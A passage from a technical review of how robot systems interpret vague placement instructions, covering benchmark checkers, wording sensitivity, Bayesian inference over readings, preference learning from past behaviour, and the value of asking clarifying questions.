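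Text2Interaction assumes that the instruction contains everything the user cares about. Thumm and colleagues point out that people also communicate without words, and suggest using gesture recognition and vision-language models to capture this. This suggestion is the most directly relevant to vague instructions. Pointing at the left end of the table while speaking would show whose left the user means, and tapping a spot would also show whether they want a margin at the edge. Pointing from across the room would be less precise, and neither gesture would show whether the robot may move the books to get there. Testing this improvement would require changes to the evaluation, because the oracle functions for the 15 tasks were written for instructions given only as a sentence. It would also require people who point at a place they actually have in mind.

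## How current robot systems are tested on vague wording

Thumm and colleagues scored 15 instructions with handwritten functions. Newer benchmarks cover many more tasks. The ones in this section score robots with a checker, a program that decides whether the final scene counts as success. A checker usually gives no partial credit for a box that stops slightly short, and its designers must choose one reading of each instruction before testing any robot.

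### RoboLab-120

RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, each with a default, a vague and a specific wording of its instruction. Bagherieh and colleagues used it to test AMP1, a system in which a general AI model directs the arm itself. They ran AMP1 ten times on each task with each wording, for a total of 3,600 episodes. They compared it with π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, two networks trained on robot demonstrations. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), and FLUX 3 Action is a world-action model, which predicts future camera images along with the robot's movements. The benchmark's leaderboard had no result for FLUX 3 Action with vague wording, so the researchers ran the released model themselves.

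| System | Default wording | Vague wording | Fall as a share of the default score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon | 85.6% | 84.0% | 2% |
| AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.8% | 79.8% | 4% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | 28.4% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 15.2% | 46% |

The 95% confidence interval around each of AMP1's default scores is about 2 points either way, so chance alone could explain its 1.6-point loss with Gemini 4 Argon and much of its 3.0-point loss with Opus 5.5. Specific wording hardly helped AMP1, which scored 87.1% with Gemini 4 Argon and stayed at 82.8% with Opus 5.5. The two trained networks lost between a third and a half of their successes.

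In RoboLab, a vague instruction omits the names or attributes of objects. In an invented example, "Put the banana in the red bowl" might become "Put the fruit in the bowl." If the table holds one piece of fruit and one bowl, the camera image provides the missing details. Linguists would call most such instructions underspecified or ambiguous, not vague. Each has a correct answer, which the robot can often find from the image.

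An instruction can identify the objects involved and still leave out the user's preferences about degree. "Place object A as far left of the table as possible" names the object and the table, but not whether the user wants a margin at the edge or minds the books being moved, and no camera image contains that information. AMP1's 84.0% is good evidence that current general models can work out which object somebody meant, but it doesn't show where the models would put object A or whether the user would like the result.

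The scores also don't measure how much the robot relied on the words. In a scene with one banana and one bowl, the robot might complete the task without any instruction. The difference between 84.0% and the score on the same 120 scenes with an empty instruction would show how much the vague sentence contributed.

### What people leave out

RoboLab's vague instructions are a useful test only if people talk to robots that way. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 750 instructions by asking 50 people to watch demonstrations of 15 tasks and write the instruction they would give another person for each. They divided every task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. For each component, they recorded whether the instruction stated it directly, referred to it in a way the listener had to resolve from the scene, or omitted it.

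For tasks with a single event, people wrote 9.1 words on average and gave 89% of the components directly. For tasks with three or more events, they wrote 15.8 words and gave only 27% directly. The instructions for these longer tasks still covered 74% of the components, because people compressed most of the remaining information into phrases such as "all the yellow objects", which a listener can expand by looking at the table.

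Xu and Wu then tested how each kind of omission affects a robot's success rate. They had a language model write controlled versions of the instructions for all 120 RoboLab tasks and ran π0.5 ten times on each version. π0.5 succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instructions spelled out every action, object and destination. The table shows how many percentage points its success rate fell when one aspect of the wording changed. The comparisons for combined moves cover only the 50 or so tasks where such wording was possible.

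| Change to the fully explicit instruction | Example | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The scene must settle which object or place is meant | "the bin on the left" | 2.8 |
| Gives the result instead of the action | "All yellow objects should be in the left bin" | 4.5 |
| Groups several moves under one verb | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 |
| Describes a whole set of objects at once | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" | 10.4 |
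| Omits the objects or destinations | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" | 11.1 |
| Gives only the purpose | "I want the objects sorted by color" | 15.2 |

π0.5 therefore coped fairly well when the scene could supply the missing information and much worse when it had to reconstruct the goal. Two other networks, π0-FAST and Cosmos3-Edge, showed the same pattern. In Bagherieh and colleagues' comparison, π0.5 lost 12.8 points with RoboLab's vague wording, which falls between the cost of omitting objects or destinations and the cost of giving only the purpose. The two studies used different baseline instructions, so the match is only approximate.

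The component scheme doesn't account for degree. "Place object A as far left of the table as possible" states the action and the object directly and gives a destination that the robot has to work out from the scene. Under Xu and Wu's definitions, it would belong in the same category as "the bin on the left", the change that reduced performance least in their results. But unlike the choice of bin, how close to the edge the user wants the object can't be seen in the scene. The participants had also just watched a demonstration of the finished task, so each instruction described a result that someone had already chosen.

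Missing information did not cause every failure. When Xu and Wu gave π0-FAST the same fully explicit commands one at a time instead of all at once, its success rate on tasks with several events rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. A low score on a long instruction can therefore come from the robot's difficulty with long sequences, even if it interpreted every word correctly.

### The same request in different words

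A robot can also fail when the instruction leaves nothing out. *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) tested three world-action models (FLUX 3 Action and two versions of Cosmos3) on twelve placement goals in four RoboLab scenes. Each model attempted every goal with three wordings from each of the scene's eight starting positions, for a total of 864 runs.

One goal, to put a mustard bottle to the right of a raisin box, was worded in three ways. The direct wording is a short command. The target-first wording is an instruction to move the bottle so that the bottle is to the right of the box. The reference-first wording is an instruction to move the bottle so that "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle". All three specify the same object to move and the same final arrangement.

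A run counted as a success if the requested relation held for one second while the object was supported, almost still and out of the gripper. Runs with target-first wording succeeded 12.2 percentage points more often than runs with reference-first wording (95% interval 8.6 to 15.4). For the mustard bottle, 20 of 24 target-first runs succeeded, compared with 2 of 24 reference-first runs.

That average understates the effect, because three of the twelve goals were already met before the robot moved and counted as successes whatever the wording. For the other nine, according to the per-goal counts, the robots succeeded in 74 of 216 runs with the direct wording and 62 with target-first wording. Reference-first wording, which describes the same relation from the other object's side, halved that to 31.

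Part of the problem arises before the arm moves. Abbas and colleagues gave the instructions as plain text to the language model that FLUX 3 Action uses to encode them, and asked it which relation each one specified. It answered correctly for all ten target-first instructions but only four of the ten reference-first ones, reversing the relation in all six errors. These are misreadings, since the sentences allow only one answer once the viewpoint is fixed. They don't prove what caused the failed runs, because the full system might use the encoded text differently.

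Scores can also overstate success. With reference-first wording, one model got a cube behind a bowl in seven of eight runs, but it failed all eight with each of the other wordings. In the run that Abbas and colleagues illustrate, the robot had moved the bowl. The checker accepted the result because it tests only the objects' relative positions. Arrangements also often didn't last. The overall success rate was 43.2% if the relation held at any point in the run, but 21.8% if it had to hold at the end.

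In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on eight tasks, ten times each, with a real robot arm, changing the phrasing and the position of the objects from run to run. They observed that π0.5 and a related VLA, π0, performed inconsistently across phrasings, while their own system, ARCHITECT, which has a language model write a robot program, handled the variations.

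Averaged over the eight tasks, ARCHITECT succeeded 81% of the time, π0.5 36% and π0 28%. These rates don't isolate the effect of wording, because the objects' positions also changed and ARCHITECT had up to five practice runs per task with an expert's corrections. They also include tasks such as folding a cloth, which π0.5 and π0 failed every time.

A robot that ignored its instructions would behave the same way under every wording, so consistency alone doesn't show understanding. *One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) tested four language models on choosing from a fixed list of robot actions. All four were better at keeping a correct choice when only the wording changed than at updating it when the task changed.

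In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on 14 household tasks. They then put it in a layout it knew from training and asked for a different object from the one in the demonstration. Over 700 episodes, it made progress towards the requested object in only 16.1% and committed to a wrong one in 70.0%. In one case, it was asked for the largest food item and reached for the bag of chips it had learned to fetch in that scene.

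Drawing a red dot on the correct target in the camera image raised the figure from 16.1% to 38.0%, but the robot still committed to a wrong target in 43.9% of episodes. The layout of the table can outweigh the whole instruction for a robot like this, so finer questions about what "far left" means hardly matter yet. A benchmark should therefore pair each rewording that keeps the task the same with one that changes it, and give credit only if the robot handles both.

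### How checkers define left, front and farthest

Scoring a spatial word automatically requires turning it into a rule. In the runs by Abbas and colleagues, the checker for left, right, front and behind used a 45-degree cone in the robot's frame of reference. An object counts as left of a bowl if it lies inside the cone that opens from the bowl towards the robot's left. The rule depends only on the angle, so an object just beside the bowl and one at the far end of the table can both pass.

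BEHAVIOR-Spatial instead sets a minimum distance. When the instruction is to put a knife to the right of a cutting board, the robot must release the knife on the countertop, on the correct side from the robot's point of view, and at least 0.17 m from the board.

The table applies both rules and the sample function from Text2Interaction to an object that a robot was asked to put to the left of a bowl. The sample function gives full marks if the object is 10 cm or more to the left. The results depend on the assumptions that the cone extends 45 degrees to each side of straight left and that BEHAVIOR-Spatial's 17 cm is a straight-line distance between centres.

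| Position relative to the bowl | 45-degree cone | BEHAVIOR-Spatial | Text2Interaction's sample function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm left | Pass | Fail | 1 |
| 20 cm left and 30 cm further from the robot | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| 5 cm left and 30 cm further from the robot | Fail | Pass | 0.5 |

No two columns match in all three rows, although every rule is a sensible definition of "left of". A robot could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another while interpreting the phrase the same way.

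FLUX 3 Action's results depended heavily on the setting. Bagherieh and colleagues asked it to put a Rubik's cube to the left of a bowl on a real table, and it succeeded in all nine trials. Abbas and colleagues used the same wording in simulation, and it succeeded in one of eight trials. The scenes, starting positions and scoring methods all differed, so neither figure measures how well the model understands "left".

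Designers also disagree about "front". *ReRef-3D* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the direction towards the camera. The instructions for BEHAVIOR-Spatial's question test use the opposite convention, in which the object farther from the camera is the one in front. BEHAVIOR-Spatial gives the model this convention with each question, so the test is fair even if the convention seems odd.

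ReRef-3D is the most relevant of these benchmarks to "as far left as possible", because it includes superlatives. It contains 33,826 instructions for moving one object in 998 simulated tabletop scenes. An instruction usually allows many positions, so Martin and colleagues accept any position that satisfies the requested relation, stays on the table and avoids collisions. They also use more lenient rules for scoring answers than for generating examples. The cone of positions that count as being in the requested direction extends 45 degrees to each side when they generate an example, and about 63 degrees when they score an answer. The wider cone would turn the failure in the second row of the table into a pass.

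For "farthest from", the rule is

distance(moved object, reference) > distance(other object, reference), for every other object on the table.

ReRef-3D's rule compares the moved object with the other objects, not with the other places it could have gone. Suppose the reference is a bowl at the right end of the 120 cm table, and the most distant other object is 50 cm from it. A robot that puts its object 51 cm from the bowl passes, even if another 50 cm of table was free. "As far left as possible" compares positions, so checking it would require the leftmost position that the user permits, a difficulty ReRef-3D avoids by setting a weaker requirement.

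Martin and colleagues had a language model rewrite each instruction in more natural English and told it to keep superlatives, so that "farthest from" would not become "far from" or "far away from". A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, checked the rewrites. Two people then judged 400 of them and accepted them all, while Gemini rejected 34. Most of the disagreements were about distance, including cases where a rewrite had replaced "farthest" with "far away".

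Gemini's objection was correct because only "farthest" has an exact answer. The people may have been following the benchmark's conventions, and one of them was an author of the paper, but their judgements fit the way people often talk. If listeners accept "far away" as a paraphrase of "farthest", some speakers who say "as far left as possible" may mean little more than "far left". A strict checker would then hold the robot to a standard the user did not intend.

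Martin and colleagues also tested whether people satisfy their rules by having three people each choose a position for the same 100 instructions. Two people's choices satisfied the rules for 97 instructions and the third's for 93, which suggests that the rules match ordinary usage well. The participants could consult an automatic check while they worked, which may have raised their scores, although they were told to keep any position they believed was correct.

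The failures were concentrated in instructions that named a region of the table, such as an edge or a corner. The sample had only six of these, and at least one person failed on five, all of which concerned corners. The benchmark sets its region boundaries at fixed fractions of the table, seen from a camera that views the square table at an angle of about 41 degrees, and people evidently drew the boundaries elsewhere. Six instructions are too few for a reliable failure rate. Still, "the left corner of the table" is closer to the instruction about object A than most of the other 94 are, and people and the checker agreed least on this type of instruction.

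### Reasonable readings that fail the check

Bagherieh and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in LIBERO-PRO, which changes the object positions and instructions in LIBERO's simulated tasks. AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 95.2% of 3,000 episodes. It did worst on the LIBERO-Goal part, scoring 81.4% and 91.4% under two kinds of change. If the three parts of the test are equal in size, LIBERO-Goal accounts for about 136 of the roughly 144 failures.

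In almost all of the failed LIBERO-Goal episodes, the model ended the attempt because it judged the task complete. After people reviewed the failed episodes, Bagherieh and colleagues concluded that AMP1's interpretations were consistent with how a person would understand the instructions but not with the checker's criteria. Their team built AMP1, so an independent review would be stronger evidence. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a model can't determine from the sentence and images alone which side of the stove a programmer chose.

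HarnessPAI, the one system that scored higher overall, reached 94.6% and 97.8% on the same two tests. Its VLA learned only from demonstrations that had passed LIBERO's checker. A hypothetical example shows how such training teaches a model the checker's definition of success. Suppose people who hear "Open the drawer" open it between 5 and 20 cm, with every distance equally likely, and the checker requires at least 14 cm. Only 40% of their attempts pass. If the training set keeps only those attempts, every demonstration in it shows a drawer open by 14 to 20 cm.

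A network that imitates the demonstrations learns the distribution

p(width | instruction, passed) ∝ p(width | instruction) × c(width),

where c is 1 for widths the checker accepts and 0 for the rest. The sentence itself supports only p(width | instruction). The network never receives the number 14, but the filter has removed every example that would have taught it to stop sooner, so it passes almost every time. A robot that opened drawers exactly as people do would pass 40% of the time. The trained network's advantage comes entirely from c, and it would be no help to a user who wanted the drawer open by 8 cm.

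ReRef-3D offers some evidence of this effect in placement. Martin and colleagues trained a model called PlaceIt3D in two ways. It scored 19.7% when trained with one acceptable point per instruction. When trained with the whole region that satisfied the benchmark's constraints, it scored 79.7% overall and 100% on simple directions such as "left of". They also changed other parts of the training, so the results don't isolate the effect of using the region. The perfect score on "left of" shows that the model learned the benchmark's boundary for the phrase, which may differ from a given user's.

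Training a robot to satisfy the checker does no harm when almost everyone would interpret the instruction the way the checker scores it. It becomes a problem when the checker's rule is stricter than ordinary usage, because a robot that follows this hidden rule then scores higher than one that interprets the instruction as a person would.

Checkers can also reject a final scene that satisfies the instruction. AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon failed 173 of RoboLab's 1,200 episodes with default wording, and Bagherieh and colleagues attribute 44 of those failures to this error. Those 44 are 3.7% of all episodes, more than twice the 1.6 percentage points that the same system lost through vague wording. When a system performs this well, scoring errors can hide the effect that the benchmark is meant to measure.

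Reviewers' judgments about which failures should count as successes can change which system ranks first. HarnessPAI leads AMP1 on LIBERO-PRO by 1.3 points, or about 39 episodes. If independent reviewers counted 40 of AMP1's roughly 136 failures on LIBERO-Goal as successes, AMP1 would move ahead, unless they also reclassified some of HarnessPAI's roughly 38 failures there.

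## Inferring the intended reading from context and past behaviour

Benchmark checkers and Text2Interaction's planner take one reading of an instruction as the goal. A robot can instead treat the instruction as evidence about what the user wants and combine it with evidence from the scene and the user's past behaviour.

### Bayes' rule over readings

Bayes' rule shows how to combine the evidence:

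p(reading | words, scene) ∝ p(words | reading, scene) × p(reading | scene).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot scales the products to add up to 1. The last term, the prior, is the probability of a reading before the user speaks. The term before it, the likelihood, is how often someone who wanted that result in that scene would choose those words.

Take the one-metre table again, and imagine 160 people who want an object somewhere on its left side. All the numbers are invented.

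| Reading | People who want it | Share who would say "as far left as possible" | People who say it | Probability given the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clearly left" | 90 | 20% | 18 | 0.3 |
| "The nearer the edge the better" | 50 | 60% | 30 | 0.5 |
| "At the edge" | 20 | 60% | 12 | 0.2 |

Before anyone speaks, "clearly left" is the most common wish, with a probability of 0.56. The user's phrase lowers this to 0.3, because most people who want that result would simply say "on the left". The ratio between the other two readings stays at 5 to 2, because people who mean either one use the phrase equally often.

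### One placement for several readings

The robot doesn't have to bet on the most probable reading. It can choose the placement y with the highest expected satisfaction,

Σ p(reading) · F_reading(y) · Q(y),

where the sum runs over the readings. The table gives F · Q for three placements, measured from the centre of the table.

| Placement | "Clearly left" (0.3) | "The nearer the edge the better" (0.5) | "At the edge" (0.2) | Expected satisfaction |
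|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 m | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 m | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.475 |

The best placement is 0.40 m. It suits the first two readings, which have a combined probability of 80%, so the robot doesn't need to decide between them. The best placement would change to 0.45 m only if the probability of "at the edge" rose above about 45%, assuming the probabilities of the other two readings stayed in a ratio of 3 to 5.

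The score of 0.70 is an average over the 60 people who say the phrase. Of these, 18 get 1.0, 30 get 0.80, and the 12 who meant "at the edge" get 0.

For plans with several steps, the robot has to multiply the values of the steps within each reading before it averages across readings. In the earlier example with two boxes, averaging at each step gave both plans 0.25. Multiplying first correctly gives 0.5 for putting both boxes at the same end and 0 for putting one at each end.

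### How listeners infer what "far left" means

A plain "far left" leaves its threshold open. *Fixing free parameters*, a textbook chapter, points out that semanticists usually say context sets the threshold without explaining how. Lassiter and Goodman's model, published in 2017, offers an explanation. Their listener infers the threshold θ and the true state s together from the utterance u. Linglib, a library of linguistic models, gives the rule as

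P(s, θ | u) ∝ P(u | s, θ) × P(s) × P(θ).

P(u | s, θ) describes a speaker who prefers words that help the listener identify s, but avoids words that cost effort.

In a small version of the model, the table is divided into five equal strips, and the user has one of them in mind, each equally likely. The user either says "far left" or says nothing. If the phrase covers the n leftmost strips, a literal listener who hears it picks the right strip with probability 1/n, compared with 1/5 after silence. The user weights each option by the square of that probability and multiplies the weight of "far left" by 0.2 for the effort of saying it. A user who has one of the n strips in mind then says "far left" with probability 5 / (5 + n²).

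| Strips that "far left" covers | How often the speaker uses the phrase for those strips | Probability of this threshold after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 17% | 17% |
| Leftmost 4 | 24% | 20% |
| Leftmost 3 | 36% | 22% |
| Leftmost 2 | 56% | 23% |
| Leftmost 1 | 83% | 17% |

If "far left" covered the whole table, the listener would learn nothing from it and the speaker would rarely use it. If it covered only the last strip, it would be very informative but seldom true. A threshold in between is therefore the most probable, though not by much. The listener also learns about the position, as the probability of the leftmost strip rises from 20% to 45% and that of the rightmost falls to about 3%.

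A robot could use such probabilities as a graded preference function for "far left", without anyone picking a cut-off such as 10 cm. Someone would still have to choose the cost of speaking and the prior over positions. The prior could come from records of where people put things on tables of that size.

The phrase "as far left as possible" includes its own threshold, much like "too long to fit in the rack", an example from *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*. A listener therefore has to infer less about how far left the user means and more about what the user would permit.

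Linguists disagree about how firmly wording can fix a threshold. Slides with the same title contrast the view that convention ties words such as "straight" and "empty" to the end of their scale with the view that every threshold is uncertain and listeners infer it. A robot built on the first view would aim for the leftmost permitted spot and count anything short of it as an error that users may forgive. A robot built on the second would assign some probability to the user having meant something looser.

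### A stated objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to objectives that a designer has written as code. They compare the designer to a speaker and the robot to a listener who asks why the speaker chose those words. Their main assumption is that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour, by the designers' true standards, in the situations they had in mind:

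P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in those situations).

The expectation is over what a robot would do if it followed the written reward. A larger β means a more skilled designer. The robot inverts this formula with Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible true reward.

The method also identifies what the robot should be uncertain about. If two possible true rewards would have led to the same behaviour in the situations the designer considered, the written reward isn't evidence for one over the other. Suppose a user chose the instruction "as far left as possible" with an empty table in mind, and the robot now finds books at the left end. The user would have given the same instruction whether or not they were willing to let the robot move books. The robot should therefore treat permission to move them as undecided, even though the literal wording seems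 to favour moving them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's reward accounted for dirt, grass and a target. The training map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test map. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through lava, because nothing in the reward reliably discouraged it. A robot that used inverse reward design treated the reward as uninformative about lava and mostly went around it. In a harder version, where the robot had to classify each square from noisy measurements before evaluating it, both robots did worse.

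To avoid the lava, the robot also had to plan cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function, which ignores how uncertain that average is. Their robot instead maximised its reward under the worst of several sampled reward functions.

This kind of caution can have odd results on the table. At 0.40 m the worst score across the three readings is 0, and at 0.45 m it is 0.45. A worst-case planner therefore chooses 0.45 m, where half of all placements fail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that worst-case planning also depends on what the robot compares each reward with. If the robot measures how far each score falls below the best possible score under that reading, the largest shortfall is 0.5 at both positions, and the rule favours neither. They acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar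 good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

Several instructions give more evidence of what a user wants than one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment, treats each reward as an observation, and combines them into one that applies more widely. This made the designers' work easier and improved the results. A household robot could likewise combine what a user said about an empty table with what they said about a crowded one.

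### Combining words with actions

People often make their meaning clear through what they do while they speak. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from both their words and their actions. CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal and works out a joint plan for the two of them, then carries out their own part and mentions a few important steps aloud. It calculates how probable the person's movements would be under each possible goal, while an LLM estimates how probable their words would be under a particular plan. CLIPS combines the two using Bayes' rule and takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

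CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the evidence about the human's plan. Otherwise, the fact that it hasn't moved could count as evidence that the plan doesn't require it to move, and therefore that the human doesn't need help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid world where the human wants one of four gems, some behind locked doors. In one problem, the human asks for a red key when three are available. The human's route shows they are heading for the yellow gem, so CLIPS picks up the key that opens the way to it. The researchers also showed the problems to 100 people, each of whom judged 15.

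| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of the chosen help that was correct | Share of the correct help that it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal reading, carried out efficiently | Not measured | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

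In 25 problems set in a simulated home, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 using both words and actions, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. GPT-4V is an old model and saw only the last frame of each animation, so its score is weak evidence about current systems.

CLIPS was better at choosing the right help than at identifying the goal, because one action can serve several goals. When the human asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both the blue and the green gem. The placement at 0.40 m also works because it serves more than one goal.

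The test was easier than a real home because CLIPS had a complete list of possible goals, with 4 in the grid world and 6 to 12 in the home. It gave each goal the same prior probability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that checking every possibility becomes impractical when there are many goals, plans and commands. The readings of "far left" include every possible threshold and every combination of permissions, so a designer would first have to reduce them to a short list.

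### Learning from past behaviour

Past behaviour can change the best placement even if the words stay the same. Suppose the robot has seen this user keep a lamp right at the edge of the table. If 50% of people who mean "at the edge" do that, but only 10% of everyone else, the probabilities change from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.17, 0.28 and 0.56. The expected satisfaction falls to 0.39 at 0.40 m and rises to 0.49 at 0.45 m, so the robot should now choose 0.45 m.

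In practice, nobody has a table of how often people with each preference keep lamps at the edge. Peng, Bobu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to supply this background knowledge in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024). Their system looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the user behaved differently for reasons the instruction doesn't explain. It then prompts GPT-4 to list the hidden preferences that could explain the difference and estimate how probable each one is. It uses the most probable preference to decide which objects matter, and trains the robot to attend to those.

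To demonstrate "throw away the can", a person steered Spot, a four-legged robot, by remote control. The person steered it straight to the bin when a shirt lay on the floor but took it around a drill. The system inferred that the user wanted to avoid electronics, and the robot later went around a laptop, although no demonstration had included one. A user who puts books right at the edge but leaves a margin for glasses would similarly reveal a preference about what "far left" means.

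In simulation, Peng and colleagues tested nine hidden preferences, such as avoiding hot objects, with 20 demonstrations for each. Their method tended to do better than one that used only the instruction and one that imitated the demonstrations directly, but the improvement was statistically significant for only four of the nine. Most people share these nine preferences. For personal ones, such as a favourite food, GPT-4's probabilities were more evenly spread, which the system could use as a signal to ask the user. In a study with 12 people, robots trained on the users' stated preferences did better than those trained on GPT-4's guesses.

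In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) argue that inferring a preference in one attempt tends to produce generic answers. Their system carries out the task using its current guess at the preference, compares the result with what the user did, and revises the guess up to three times. It also splits each preference into parts and drops any part that the user's other examples don't support.

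The system was tested on ten simulated users who collected objects in a grid world, each with a favourite and a disliked colour and shape. It scored 1.40, compared with −0.07 for an agent given no information about the preferences and 2.06 for one given all of them. It achieved 69% of the possible improvement, although the overlap between the inferred and true preferences was only 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A partly wrong inference about preferences can still lead to the right action, just as several readings of "far left" can lead to the same spot.

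### Separating errors of inference from errors of planning

When a robot's plan doesn't match the user's preference, the robot may have misjudged the preference, or inferred it correctly and planned badly. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, separate these causes by giving the planner the true preference and measuring the remaining error. Thumm and colleagues' oracle agent works on the same principle.

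The benchmark contains 290 preferences and 5,000 test cases in 50 simulated scenes. In each case, the model receives three examples of past behaviour and an incomplete instruction for a new scene, such as "Prepare an apple." The examples don't state the preference and also show other habits, so the model has to infer which habit matters for the instruction.

Xu and colleagues compared three conditions. The model either planned directly from the examples, stated the preference before planning, or received the true preference. They counted how many steps someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. The correct plans averaged 15.8 steps for preferences about where things go and 35.9 for preferences about the order of tasks. GPT-5.5 received the examples as text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received video.

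| Model and type of preference | Planned directly | Stated the preference first | Received the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, where things go | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, where things go | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5, order of tasks | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order of tasks | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is inferring the preference, not generating the actions. Their results support this for preferences about where things go. GPT-5.5 made 2.41 errors when it stated the preference first, and 0.14 when it was given the true preference. For preferences about the order of tasks, having the true preference only reduced errors from 12.48 to 9.77, so most of those errors came from planning.

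Having the model state the preference before giving the plan roughly halved the errors, but most of that gain came from telling it to look for a preference. When Gemini had to infer the preference silently and output only the plan, its placement errors fell from 8.72 to 4.56, almost as low as the 4.28 it reached when it stated the preference.

The researchers also measured how often the models identified the right preference. For where things go, GPT-5.5 was right 92.5% of the time with the examples and 82.0% without them, so it could guess most of these preferences without knowing anything about the user. For the order of tasks, its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 18.7% without the examples, so it relied heavily on them. Gemini reached 63.3% and 52.1% with the examples, which suggests that extracting a preference from video is still difficult.

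These figures probably overstate what a robot could infer at home. The prompt listed all the possible preferences, and a rule-based program produced the demonstrations, so the behaviour was more consistent than a person's. The main experiments by Xu and colleagues also excluded preferences about the details of a single action, such as whether to fill a glass halfway or completely. Of all the preferences in the benchmark, these are the most similar to a preference about how far left an object should go.

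### When the prior decides

More observations of a user help only if the possible readings of an instruction predict different behaviour. If books have always covered the left end of the table, a user who wants things at the very edge and one who is happy with "clearly left" may both have put everything next to the books. Even a hundred such observations would not change the probabilities of the two readings, so the robot would follow its prior, which usually reflects what other people want.

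A prior of this kind works well for typical users but repeatedly fails the same atypical ones. For the 20% of users who mean "at the edge", the robot puts the object at 0.40 m every time they give the instruction, unless something in their behaviour sets them apart. GPT-5.5's 82.0% without examples has the same weakness, because the model has no information about which users are the exceptions.

A confident prior can also hide the problem. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to "clearly left", 0.05 to "the nearer the edge the better", and 0 to any reading that uses the user's left. At 0.40 m it expects a satisfaction of 0.99. If the user meant "the nearer the edge the better" but on their own left, the true score is 0, while the mirror-image spot would have scored 0.80. The robot can't detect this gap from its own calculation, because its forecast of 0.99 relies on the same wrong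 probabilities as its choice of placement.

Later evidence can correct a low probability but not a probability of zero. If the reading "the user's left" starts at 1% and each new observation is five times as likely under that reading as under the others, three independent observations raise it to 56%. If it starts at 0, no observation can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies every likelihood by the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise don't expect their method to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

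## Asking the user which reading is meant

When past behaviour doesn't show which reading a user means, the robot can ask. A question is useful only if the answer could change what the robot does, and in the table scene some answers would change its actions far more than others.

### When a question is worth asking

Let V_r(y) = F_r(y) · Q(y) be the score of placement y under reading r. If the user always answers correctly, then

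Value of asking = Σ p(r) · max V_r(y) − max Σ p(r) · V_r(y).

The sums run over the readings and the maxima over the placements. In the first term, the robot hears the answer and picks the best placement for that reading. In the second, it must pick one placement for all the readings. The difference is the average gap the answer would remove.

On the one-metre table, a robot that doesn't ask does best at 0.40 m to the left of the centre.

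| Reading | Probability | Score at 0.40 m | Best score if the robot knows the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clearly left" | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "The nearer the edge the better" | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "At the edge" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Asking which reading the user means is therefore worth at most 0.10. All of that gain comes from the 20% of users who mean "at the edge", because the robot would put the object at 0.40 m for everyone else whether or not it asked.

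Suppose the robot knows that the user means "the nearer the edge the better" but not whose left they mean, and that both viewpoints are equally likely. Every spot on one half of the table scores 0 if the user meant the other half. The best guess therefore scores 0.80 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.40. A robot that knows the viewpoint always scores 0.80, so asking raises the average score by 0.40, four times as much as asking about degree.

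Which question is more valuable depends on how likely each reading is. If the more likely viewpoint has probability p, asking about it is worth 0.80 · (1 − p), which falls to 0.10 once the robot is 87.5% sure. The value of asking about degree rises as more users mean "at the edge", peaking at about 0.22 when their share reaches 45%. Beyond that, the robot would go to the edge without asking. In this example, a robot that may ask only one question should usually ask about the frame of reference.

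### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

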